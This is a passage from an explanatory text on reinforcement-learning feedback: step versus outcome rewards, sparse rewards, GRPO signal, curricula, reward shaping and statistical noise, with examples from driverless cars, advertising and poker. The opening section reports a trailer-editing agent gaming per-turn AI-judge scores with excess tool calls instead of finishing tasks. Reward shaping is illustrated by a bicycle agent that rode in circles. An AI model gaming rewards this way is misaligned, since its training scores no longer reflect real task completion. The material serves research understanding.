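Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested step rewards on agents that edit movie trailers. They trained versions of the same 9-billion-parameter model for 50 updates on 716 tasks and evaluated each version four times on each of 81 tasks from other films. The tasks ranged from selecting shots to "Fine Cut", which involves adding sound and transitions and took more than 60 turns on average. One version received only a final score, through GRPO. Two others also received a score for every turn from an AI judge. In one, the judge's scores counted throughout training, and in the other, their weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

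| Training | Fine Cut score | Overall score | Runs that hit a limit before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Final score only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores throughout | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores early, then final score only | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

Permanent turn scores made the agent worse overall because it could earn them without finishing the task. It made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 when trained on final scores alone, and often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of budget. Late in training, the turn scores kept rising while the final scores fell.

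Nearly all of the benefit from early turn scores came from Fine Cut. On the three shorter task types the average was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for final scores alone. Long attempts may gain more because they mix good and bad turns. In the untrained model's Fine Cut attempts, the judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad, and a single final score treats them all alike. (AI judges also produced the whole of the final score for Fine Cut, so that result depends on their taste.)

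*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that maximizing total step reward is guaranteed to give the best outcome only if every choice that is best for the step rewards is also best for the outcome. One way to meet this condition is *potential-based shaping*, which keeps the final reward, assigns each situation a progress score and adds the change in that score at each step. An agent that goes back and forth then gains nothing, because it loses on the way back what it earned on the way out. With a judge that rewards every sensible-looking tool call, an agent can still earn reward without making progress.

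### When the outcome alone is enough

Many researchers took it for granted that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that this is often untrue for a fixed set of past episodes. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then trains on them as if someone had observed them directly. For a policy π, the error in its estimated total reward is at most about

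H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of episodes, R is the set of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which π favors any combination of situation and action, compared with the policy that produced the data.

Suppose the baker chooses at random among ten options for each of five decisions, and each option adds a fixed amount to the score. A new recipe uses each of its options ten times as often as the old data did, so C is 10. The program can learn the contributions of the 50 options from loaves that combine them differently, so it does not need an exact match to the whole recipe, which would turn up only once in 100,000 loaves.

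"No harder" here means up to a power of the horizon H, which can still be a large difference. For a closely related setting, Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner given only total rewards needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes to come within ε points of the best policy. The known minimum with step rewards is on the order of H³/ε², so for a task with 60 decisions the difference is a factor of about 60.

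Outcome labels can also teach a model to judge steps in practice. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a model read math solutions, judged each step and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depended only on that verdict. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. For AI agents' actions, a similar measure rose only from 43.7 to 49.1. This may be because a single bad action often does not decide whether an agent succeeds, so the outcome gives less information about that action.

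The guarantee from Jia and colleagues holds only if the total reward is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that outcome-only learning can need on the order of 2^H episodes if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds. For example, random attempts at a lock with 20 two-way switches put each switch in the right position half the time, so C is only 2, but only about one attempt in a million opens the lock. All the others look equally bad. If each switch had a light showing whether it was right, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

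A learner that sees only the sum of its step rewards can need far more data than one that sees each reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows this for learners that collect their own data, using a problem with only two decisions and with rewards that depend on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees both step rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, but one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d. Each step reward is informative on its own, but the two offset each other over most actions, which makes the outcome-only version as hard as a known problem in which the reward is flat except for actions close to an unknown direction.

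This does not contradict the positive results, because the assumptions differ:

| Result | Data | How steps make up the outcome | Coverage | Cost of seeing only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed | Sum | Good | At most a power of H |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed | Sum | Good | A factor of about H |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed | Every step must succeed | Good | Exponential in H |
| Chen and colleagues | Learner's own | Sum | Good coverage is possible | A factor of about H |
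| Chen and colleagues | Learner's own | Sum of two rewards | Too many distinct actions to cover | Exponential in d |

The positive results also assume that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one, or something very close to it.

Math training for language models does not fit neatly into any row. A proof resembles the lock because one wrong step can ruin it, but a trained model does not choose its steps at random. If it gets each of 60 steps right 95% of the time, about 4.6% of its attempts succeed, and GRPO can compare those successes with the failures. At 50% per step, about one attempt in 10^18 would succeed.

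## Sparse rewards: how much one result can teach

A reward is *sparse* if it is zero for nearly all attempts and only the rare success is informative. The lock with 20 two-way switches has a sparse reward but otherwise ideal feedback. The result comes at once, the same setting always gives the same result, nobody can dispute whether the lock is open, and an attempt costs almost nothing. But only one of its 2^20 (1,048,576) settings opens it. At one random attempt per second, the first success takes about 12 days on average, or about 34 years with 30 switches.

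Sparsity is a different problem from noise. Repeating a trial helps if the result varies by chance, but retrying a failed combination on a lock gives no new information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. Automatic checks are usually less noisy than human preferences, but successes may be so rare that training resembles estimating the frequency of a rare event.

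### Searching with and without a direction

Whether a sparse reward makes learning hopeless depends on what else the learner can observe. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a "combination lock" built like the 60-room maze, with a reward only at the end of the chain. If a learner explores by occasionally choosing at random, its regret grows exponentially with the horizon H.

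*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar problem to show how much better a learner can do. A boat starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid. Each move takes it down one row and either left or right, and a chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure or a bomb. The learner has two buttons but does not know which one moves the boat right in each cell. Pressing buttons at random reaches the chest about once in 2^N episodes, or about once in 10^15 when N = 50.

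A learner that moves right wherever it knows which button does so, and guesses elsewhere, needs at most 50 episodes and about 25 on average. The reward is just as sparse, but after every press the learner sees which way the boat went. The learner also needs a reason to keep going, because each move to the right carries a small penalty. Osband and colleagues give it one by having it assume that an unopened chest contains treasure. A learner that considers only the immediate gain from each move turns back and never opens the chest.

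The advantage also holds for neural networks. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a standard method could not solve grids deeper than about 14 rows within 100,000 episodes. A method that favored uncertain actions solved a 250-row grid in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes each.

The lock with 20 switches provides no such help. A language model working on a math problem is often in a similar position. It can read its own reasoning, but its only feedback on that reasoning is the verdict on the final answer.

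### Bits in a pass or fail

Information theory measures a result by how much uncertainty it removes. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass or fail carries on average

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail result carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when the success rate is 50%. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries only 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits. The average is the same at 99%, where nearly every result is a success that the learner expected.

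GRPO has a further problem with low success rates, because it learns by comparing attempts at the same question. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, the update is zero. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both results as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

which is about Gp when p is small. With eight attempts at a 1% success rate, the chance is just under 8%, so about 92% of groups teach nothing. A group would need about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of containing a success.

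In the extreme case, a sparse reward teaches the model nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The program was working correctly, but the task was far too hard for the model, so every attempt failed and there were no differences in reward to learn from.

For groups in general, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, proved that under mild assumptions the expected squared size of the update g from one question satisfies

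E[‖g‖²] ∝ p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G).

The learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail result with pass probability p. The signal is largest at p = 0.5, where the results differ most.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that eight attempts give both results | p(1 − p), as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 4% |
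| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 0.0008% | 0.0004% |

This version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives rare successes more weight, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that favors hard questions even more. With that method, more of the training questions provided a learning signal than with GRPO. Neither dividing nor the new method helps when every attempt at a question fails.

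A low success rate slows learning even without sampling error. Suppose one number θ determines the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training follows the exact gradient. The gradient is p(1 − p), so θ rises at a rate of p(1 − p) and p rises at a rate of p²(1 − p)². Reaching 50% takes about nine times as long from 0.1% as from 1%. A learner that starts at 1% spends 88% of its time to 50% getting to 10%, which looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump on a chart.

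Trainers can avoid some of the waste by choosing questions that the current model answers correctly about half the time. Sun, Shen and colleagues did this and also reused recent attempts. Training took 23% to 62% less time to reach the same performance across six combinations of model and dataset, and part of that reduction came from the reuse.

### Are there too few bits?

The longer an episode is, the more computation each bit of feedback takes. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens to receive at most one bit, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Ord concludes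 that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining.

The lower the success rate, the wider the gap between what a model learns from seeing the right answer and what it learns from a pass or fail. If an untrained model has to pick one word out of 100,000 equally likely ones, seeing the right word gives it 16.6 bits of information, while a pass or fail on a random guess gives it 0.00018 bits on average. The two are equal only once the model is right half the time. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation, a model that starts from nothing would spend nearly all of its training at success rates where a pass or fail gives it almost no information. This is a good explanation for why reinforcement learning on language models starts from a pretrained model.

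In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines tested one consequence of the low information content by freezing a language model and training only a small add-on. One run used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each, which can provide at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store those bits, and it learned as well as a model whose weights could all change. The result fits Ord's estimate, but it also shows that 320,000 bits were enough for a large improvement in math.

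Those few bits may help a model a lot because they concern the right objective. A pass or fail measures whether the model can solve a math problem, while much of what it learns from predicting text has no bearing on that. A pretrained model also has many useful strategies already, and picking the best of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. Ord accepts part of this argument, noting that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and that the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little.

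On this view, reinforcement learning makes a small, precise change to a model that is already close to the goal. *RL's Razor* supports the claim that the change is small. Of the many possible solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones that stayed close to the original model's behavior.

Both arguments imply that the model's starting point matters, and experiments support this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of pretraining. Reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens raised accuracy on grade-school math from about 2% to 18%. But at some early stages, runs with different random seeds failed to improve. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) found no benefit on a multiplication task when reinforcement learning began too early.

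The real disagreement is whether the number of bits still limits learning once a model succeeds fairly often. A good test would give two copies of a model the same problems and the same computation, but train one on worked solutions and the other on passes and fails. The solutions have to come from elsewhere. If a model copies its own successful answers, the only new information is that they passed. (With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, such copying is the same update as the policy gradient.)

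*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* comes close to this test. Reinforcement learning did better when reference solutions were scarce. When there were many, training on them alone did better if the model had 8 or 32 tries at each problem, while adding reinforcement learning afterward gave the best accuracy on a single try. The solutions therefore taught the model something useful that the outcomes did not, but training on the outcomes as well still helped. A sharper test would replace pass or fail with a more detailed score while holding the success rate fixed. If the number of bits in the feedback is what limits learning, learning should speed up roughly in proportion to the bits added.

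Evidence from scaling doesn't settle the question. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more computation when the model is used takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are thin. Even if the estimate is right, a constant shortage of bits would not explain it. If every score took 10,000 times more computation to reach, the next tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. The shortage would have to get worse during training, which could happen if the model's answers keep getting longer.

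### Easier problems and demonstrations

The most direct remedy is to start with problems that the model can sometimes solve. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a map with ten paths of ten points each, leading out from the same center. The model had to write out the path to a given endpoint. It never succeeded, and four training methods did not change that. One of them, VinePPO, gave every step a score of zero because none of its extra continuations succeeded.

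Mixing in an equal number of maps with five paths of five points solved the problem, with no change to the training algorithm. With two other kinds of easy map, the model mastered the easy maps but still failed the hard ones. On maps with two paths, it learned to check only two paths before answering. On maps with paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

A *curriculum* orders or mixes problems by difficulty so that each level prepares the learner for the next. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) shows mathematically that if the levels are too far apart, reward at the next level stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. While the reward is still flat, a trainer may find it hard to tell from it whether the run is slow or will never improve.

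Demonstrations can also make success more likely. If someone sets the first 12 switches of the lock correctly, random attempts at the other eight succeed once in 256 tries on average. Some methods for training language models give the learner the opening of a stronger model's solution and have it complete the rest. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead rewrites hard problems in easier forms. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

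*RL's Razor* found that training a model to imitate whole demonstrations can move it arbitrarily far from its original behavior. Reinforcement learning reached similar performance on the new task and preserved earlier skills much better.

### Partial credit and reward shaping

Partial credit gives some failed attempts a higher reward than others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles in an invented language. The original model solved none of them in 128 attempts, and training that rewarded only full passes did not help. When each program was rewarded for the share of tests it passed, the model began to improve, but it stopped improving after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

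The solution was to use partial credit as a warm-up and then reward only full passes. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed to nearly 100%. Partial credit worked because a program can pass one test before any program passes them all. On the maps, VinePPO's step scores could not provide this early signal because they depended on complete successes.

Rewarding partial progress requires someone to build checks for it. *T1* (2026) describes training agents to work in a computer terminal, where a reward for complete success was zero on many tasks. Its developers could score partial progress because they had given each task separate checks for its requirements. Another dataset they considered had too few checks for this.

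Partial credit can also rise without a single success. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers first trained a model to avoid the correct answers and then rewarded it for getting closer to them. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave an exactly correct answer. *VeriGate* (2026) limits this risk by using a model's scores for individual steps only when the final verdicts give no signal. This reduced the number of questions stuck at zero, although reward on the hardest ones hardly improved.

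*Reward shaping* adds rewards for progress to the original reward, and it can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Because the program earned extra reward for heading toward the goal and lost nothing for heading away, it learned to ride in circles.

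Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to prevent this. Their answer was potential-based shaping. With Φ(s) as the progress score of situation s, it adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, a full circle on the bicycle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that such shaping never changes which policy is best, and that any other kind of added reward may do so unless the environment meets further conditions.

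The guarantee does not cover learning speed. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping produces the same updates as adding Φ to the learner's initial value estimates. Shaping therefore supplies prior knowledge, and it helps only as far as that knowledge is right. For the lock, the obvious Φ is the number of correct switches, but only someone who already knows the combination can calculate it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a simulated running robot and found that learning was only marginally faster, though less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

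### Written critiques

A message can carry much more than one bit. If the lock reported the position of the first wrong switch after each failure, a learner would open it in 11 attempts on average. Each new switch is wrong half the time, so the learner would fail about ten times before succeeding.

Many programming environments already provide messages like this. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows a model its failed attempt and the error message, then measures the probability the model now gives each token it wrote. It then trains the model to give those same probabilities without seeing the message. On hard tasks with pass or fail rewards, this method found solutions as often as repeated independent attempts did, with a third as many tries. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a corrected second answer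 and trains it to give that answer the first time.

Critiques may speed up learning more than they improve final performance. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained a small model to write instructions for a larger one. Adding written critiques to the numerical reward made training up to 2.4 times faster but improved final performance only modestly. A critique also helps only if the model can understand it, and a weak model may read an accurate error message without knowing what to change. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a model acting as its own teacher relies on its existing ability to interpret the feedback.

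## Outcome noise: how many trials it takes to tell a good policy from a bad one

A program that fails a test will usually fail it again, so one failure with a good error message can teach a learner a lot. But a poker player who loses a hand may have played it perfectly. When chance affects results, the learner has to repeat trials until the luck averages out. More trials are needed when results vary more or when the learner wants to detect a smaller difference.

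### The sample-size formula

Suppose a learner tries policies A and B n times each. Results under either policy have a standard deviation of σ, and the true averages differ by Δ. The difference between the two observed averages then has a standard error, meaning its own standard deviation, of

σ√(2/n).

Researchers usually accept a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the policies are equally good, chance produces a gap that large only 5% of the time, which is the meaning of "5% significance". Researchers also want a good chance of noticing a real difference. An observed difference falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one 20% of the time, so a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors passes the test 80% of the time. Statisticians call this 80% *power*. Setting Δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

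n ≈ 16σ²/Δ² trials per group.

The number of trials therefore grows with the variance σ² divided by the square of the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the trials.

A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is close to 0.25 when p is near 50%. Telling a success rate of 50% from one of 60% therefore takes about 16 × 0.25/0.1² = 400 trials per group, and telling 50% from 52% takes 10,000. A team that gets from 50% to 60% through five two-point gains needs about 25 times as many trials to confirm each gain as it would to confirm a single ten-point gain, or about 125 times as many for all five.

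A learner needs fewer trials to choose between two policies than to show with confidence which is better. After 1,000 trials each, the 52% policy is ahead of the 50% policy about 81% of the time, so picking the leader is a good bet even though the evidence is far too weak to publish. Policy-gradient training works in a similar way, by taking many small steps that are each unreliable but point in the right direction on average. Requiring stronger evidence makes sense when a wrong choice is harmful or hard to reverse, as with a new drug.

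### Choosing among many policies

Finding the best of several options with as few trials as possible is called *best-arm identification*, after the arms of the slot machines in the bandit problem. The number of trials has a lower limit that no method can avoid. To reject option i, a learner has to rule out the possibility that i is really slightly better than the apparent best, and only trials of option i provide evidence about that. If results follow a normal distribution and option i is worse than the best by Δᵢ, each trial shifts the natural logarithm of the odds by Δᵢ²/(2σ²) on average. A method that finds the best option at least 95% of the time, whatever the true averages are, needs an average shift of at least 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65. It must therefore try option i at least

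5.3σ²/Δᵢ²

times on average, and the total is at least the sum of this over all the inferior options.

Suppose a developer has 20 prompts for a language model, one of which works 60% of the time and the others 50%. To identify the best one, the developer needs at least about 130 trials of each inferior prompt, or roughly 2,500 in all. A prompt that works only 30% of the time would need about 15. Good methods therefore drop clearly worse prompts early and spend most of their trials on those close to the best.

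A small gap between policies matters less to a learner that cares only about regret. Halving the gap quadruples the trials needed to detect it but halves the loss on each trial, so the total loss only doubles. If the gap is too small to detect in the time available, ignoring it loses little. The worst gap is just too small to detect. Over T trials with two options, that gap is about 1/√T, and missing it leads to a total loss of about √T, which is why no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √T.

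Testing many policies also makes it likely that the top scorer was lucky. If 20 policies all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 100 trials, the standard error of each observed rate is five percentage points, and the best of the 20 will show about 59% on average, purely by chance. If one of the 20 has a true rate of 55% and the rest stay at 50%, the better policy scores highest only about 23% of the time. Testing the winner again on fresh trials gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate, but doesn't help find the best policy if the first round eliminated it.

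### Failures that almost never happen

Noise is hardest to overcome when the event of interest is rare. If a policy fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Someone who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

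Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. Rare events such as deaths roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so the formula is again a variance divided by a squared difference. With a human death rate of λ₀ per mile and a rate of λ for the cars, the number of miles is about

6.2λ/(λ₀ − λ)².

The constant is smaller than 16 because the calculation treats the human rate as known and tests only for an improvement. For a death rate 20% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock get 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For 5%, they get 215 billion miles. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that Kalra and Paddock ignore aerospace research from almost 25 years before their report, but their arithmetic still holds.

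By the end of June 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in RAND's first calculation. At the 2013 national rate, human driving over that distance would lead to about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would be only borderline evidence. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

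More common crashes give much clearer evidence. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and reports 95% fewer crashes that cause a serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, about 183 instead of an expected 1,024. Luck can't plausibly explain differences this large.

The effect is large, so measuring it is much easier than in RAND's examples. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without such a crash would have been enough to show that Waymo's cars were safer. An improvement of only 20% would have taken about 590 million miles to show, more than twice the distance the cars have driven so far.

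Estimates become noisier when the data are broken down. In Atlanta, the cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which is reported as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The totals also combine many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the miles into smaller portions reduces statistical power, so the data are much better at showing that the cars have been safe overall than at showing whether the latest update made them safer.

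*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, also found a large benefit. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample there was small. A fair comparison also required a lot of judgment, because around half of all human crashes go unreported. More miles would reduce the random error in these figures but would not correct a benchmark that was too high or too low.

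Other drivers also add noise to the record. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that involved an injury or an airbag and found that someone else had made a serious mistake in many of them. A better driver can avoid some of these crashes, but others would have happened whatever policy the car followed.

### Why advertisers don't know whether their ads work

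Advertising experiments can be surprisingly uninformative, even though a company can show an ad to a million randomly chosen people, withhold it from a million others and compare their purchases within weeks. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) reached this conclusion from 25 such experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads.

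The typical retail campaign cost $0.14 per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it had to raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales were $7 per person, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. The sample-size formula gives 16 × (75/0.35)², or about 735,000 people per group, just to detect that a campaign with this return had any effect.

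A company usually wants to know whether the ads were worth the money, which is harder to measure. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by $0.28 per person, so telling a 25% return from no return means detecting a difference of $0.07. That takes about 18 million people per group. For a 10% return, it takes about 115 million per group, and the two groups together would include most of the population of the United States.

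Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To do the same for a 10% return, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median experiment by a financial firm 1,241 times larger. Financial firms need larger experiments because most people never open an account and the few who do are worth a great deal. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the published version of the work, reports a median confidence interval for the return that is more than 100 percentage points wide.

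An experiment that is too small can also mislead when its result is statistically significant. With 100,000 people per group, the expected effect of the typical campaign is about one standard error, so the experiment misses the effect roughly three quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, the estimate passes the test because chance has raised it, and it averages about 2.2 times the true effect. Lewis and Rao point out this exaggeration in their own example.

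Using ordinary sales records instead of experiments doesn't solve the problem. Companies aim ads at people who are already likely to buy, and Lewis and Rao calculate that even slight targeting can create a difference in sales 600 times larger than the effect of the ad. They also find that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if the feedback is too noisy to show which of them is right.

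### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker has the same problem. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against Claudico, a leading program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Claudico lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Professionals consider that margin huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) points out that it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

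Their solution was to subtract luck from the score. The general technique uses a *control variate*, a quantity that varies along with the result and whose true average is known. If v is the result, w is the control variate and ω is its average, the corrected result is

v − c(w − ω).

The correction averages zero, so it does not change the expected result. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the standard result that the best choice of c multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of trials needed by only a quarter, and a reduction of nine tenths requires a correlation of about 0.95.

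In poker, the estimated value of a player's cards can serve as a control variate. Suppose a player wins 12 chips with a pair of aces, and a program estimates that aces are worth 10 chips more than an average hand. The corrected score is 2 chips. Even if aces are really worth only 6 chips more, the corrections average zero over all possible deals, because they are calculated using the known probability of each deal. A bad estimate leaves more noise in the score but does not favor either player.

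AIVAT applies this correction to the cards and to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, since good poker players vary their play unpredictably. It also scores the hand as if that player had held each of the other possible private cards, weighted by how likely the player would have been to make the same bets with them. Burch and colleagues measured the effect over a million hands between two copies of the same program:

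| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed, compared with counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 100% |
| Correcting for the luck of the cards | 21.3 | 67% |
| Also considering other private cards | 16.1 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

Cutting the standard deviation to less than a third reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT was even more effective for DeepStack, another poker program. Pluribus, a program that played against five professionals at a time, lost chips overall, but Kim and Sandholm recount that AIVAT showed it had played at a superhuman level.

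How much AIVAT reduces noise depends on how good its value estimates are. In a tiny version of poker, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players used the strategy the estimates were based on. When one player instead called or raised at random, it removed between 48% and 75%.

Kim and Sandholm also show that the method can be abused. By adjusting the value estimates after seeing 10,000 hands played by Pluribus and its opponents, they made every player appear to win more than two big blinds per hand. This is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss, and poker players consider even a twentieth of that win rate immense. Other adjustments produced statistically significant evidence both that a player had won and that the same player had lost. Researchers therefore have to choose the value estimates before they see the data. Another technique, which gives less weight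 to uncertain estimates, cut the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it can introduce some bias.

### Other ways to reduce noise

*Pairing* tests both policies under the same conditions. If the paired results have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is

16σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ².

If two language models have success rates of 50% and 52%, telling them apart takes about 10,000 questions per model when each answers a separate set. If both answer the same questions and get the same result on 90% of them, the correlation between their results, ρ, is about 0.8 and about 2,000 questions are enough. With separate sets, the other 8,000 are needed only to average out chance differences in difficulty between the sets.

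Evaluators can also pair trials by giving both policies the same random conditions. An engineer can test two driving policies in a simulator with the same random traffic, and a card-game organizer can deal the same cards to two tables. These *shared random conditions* work best in short episodes, because once the policies make different choices, they meet different situations and the correlation between their results tends to fade. Pairing is also impossible for many of the most important outcomes. For example, researchers can't observe whether the same patient survives a fatal disease both on a drug and on a placebo.

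A learner can also increase the difference between policies instead of reducing the noise. One retailer studied by Lewis and Rao raised its ad spending from $0.11 to $0.39 per person between two campaigns, and the standard error of the estimated return fell from 57 percentage points to 15. However, the second campaign measured the return on heavy advertising, which is a slightly different quantity.

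Larger groups are the simplest remedy, but the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of trials, and only if the trials are independent. If every pair of results in a group has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below ρσ², however large n gets. For example, pupils at one school share teachers and a neighborhood. If the correlation between their test scores is 0.05, then 1,000 pupils tell a researcher about as much about a new teaching method as 20 pupils from 20 different schools. Adding another 1,000 pupils from the same school would achieve almost nothing. Averaging also leaves untouched any mistake that a verifier makes every time, and it can't settle a disagreement among people about what counts as success.

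### Cheap trials and slow ones

Telling a 50% success rate from a 52% one takes 20,000 trials in total. A developer who can run 1,000 attempts by an AI model in parallel, at five minutes each, finishes in 100 minutes. AlphaZero's 44 million training games would have been enough for 2,200 such comparisons. When trials are cheap and can run in parallel, noise adds computation but very little waiting, and a learner can average it out within a single round.

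In medicine, researchers can also run trials in parallel, but each one is expensive. A trial with 2,000 patients and a five-year outcome can reliably detect a difference in survival of about six percentage points if roughly half the patients survive. Detecting two points takes ten times as many patients. If they all enroll at once, the wait is still five years, but a rare disease may not have 20,000 patients. Researchers then have to recruit over many years or accept that they will miss small improvements.

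Noise is most harmful where trials have to happen one after another. A central bank that makes eight interest-rate decisions a year would take 2,500 years to make 20,000 of them. It would take a century to make the 800 needed to detect even a ten-point difference in success rates, assuming the economy stayed the same throughout and each decision's effects could be separated from those of the last.

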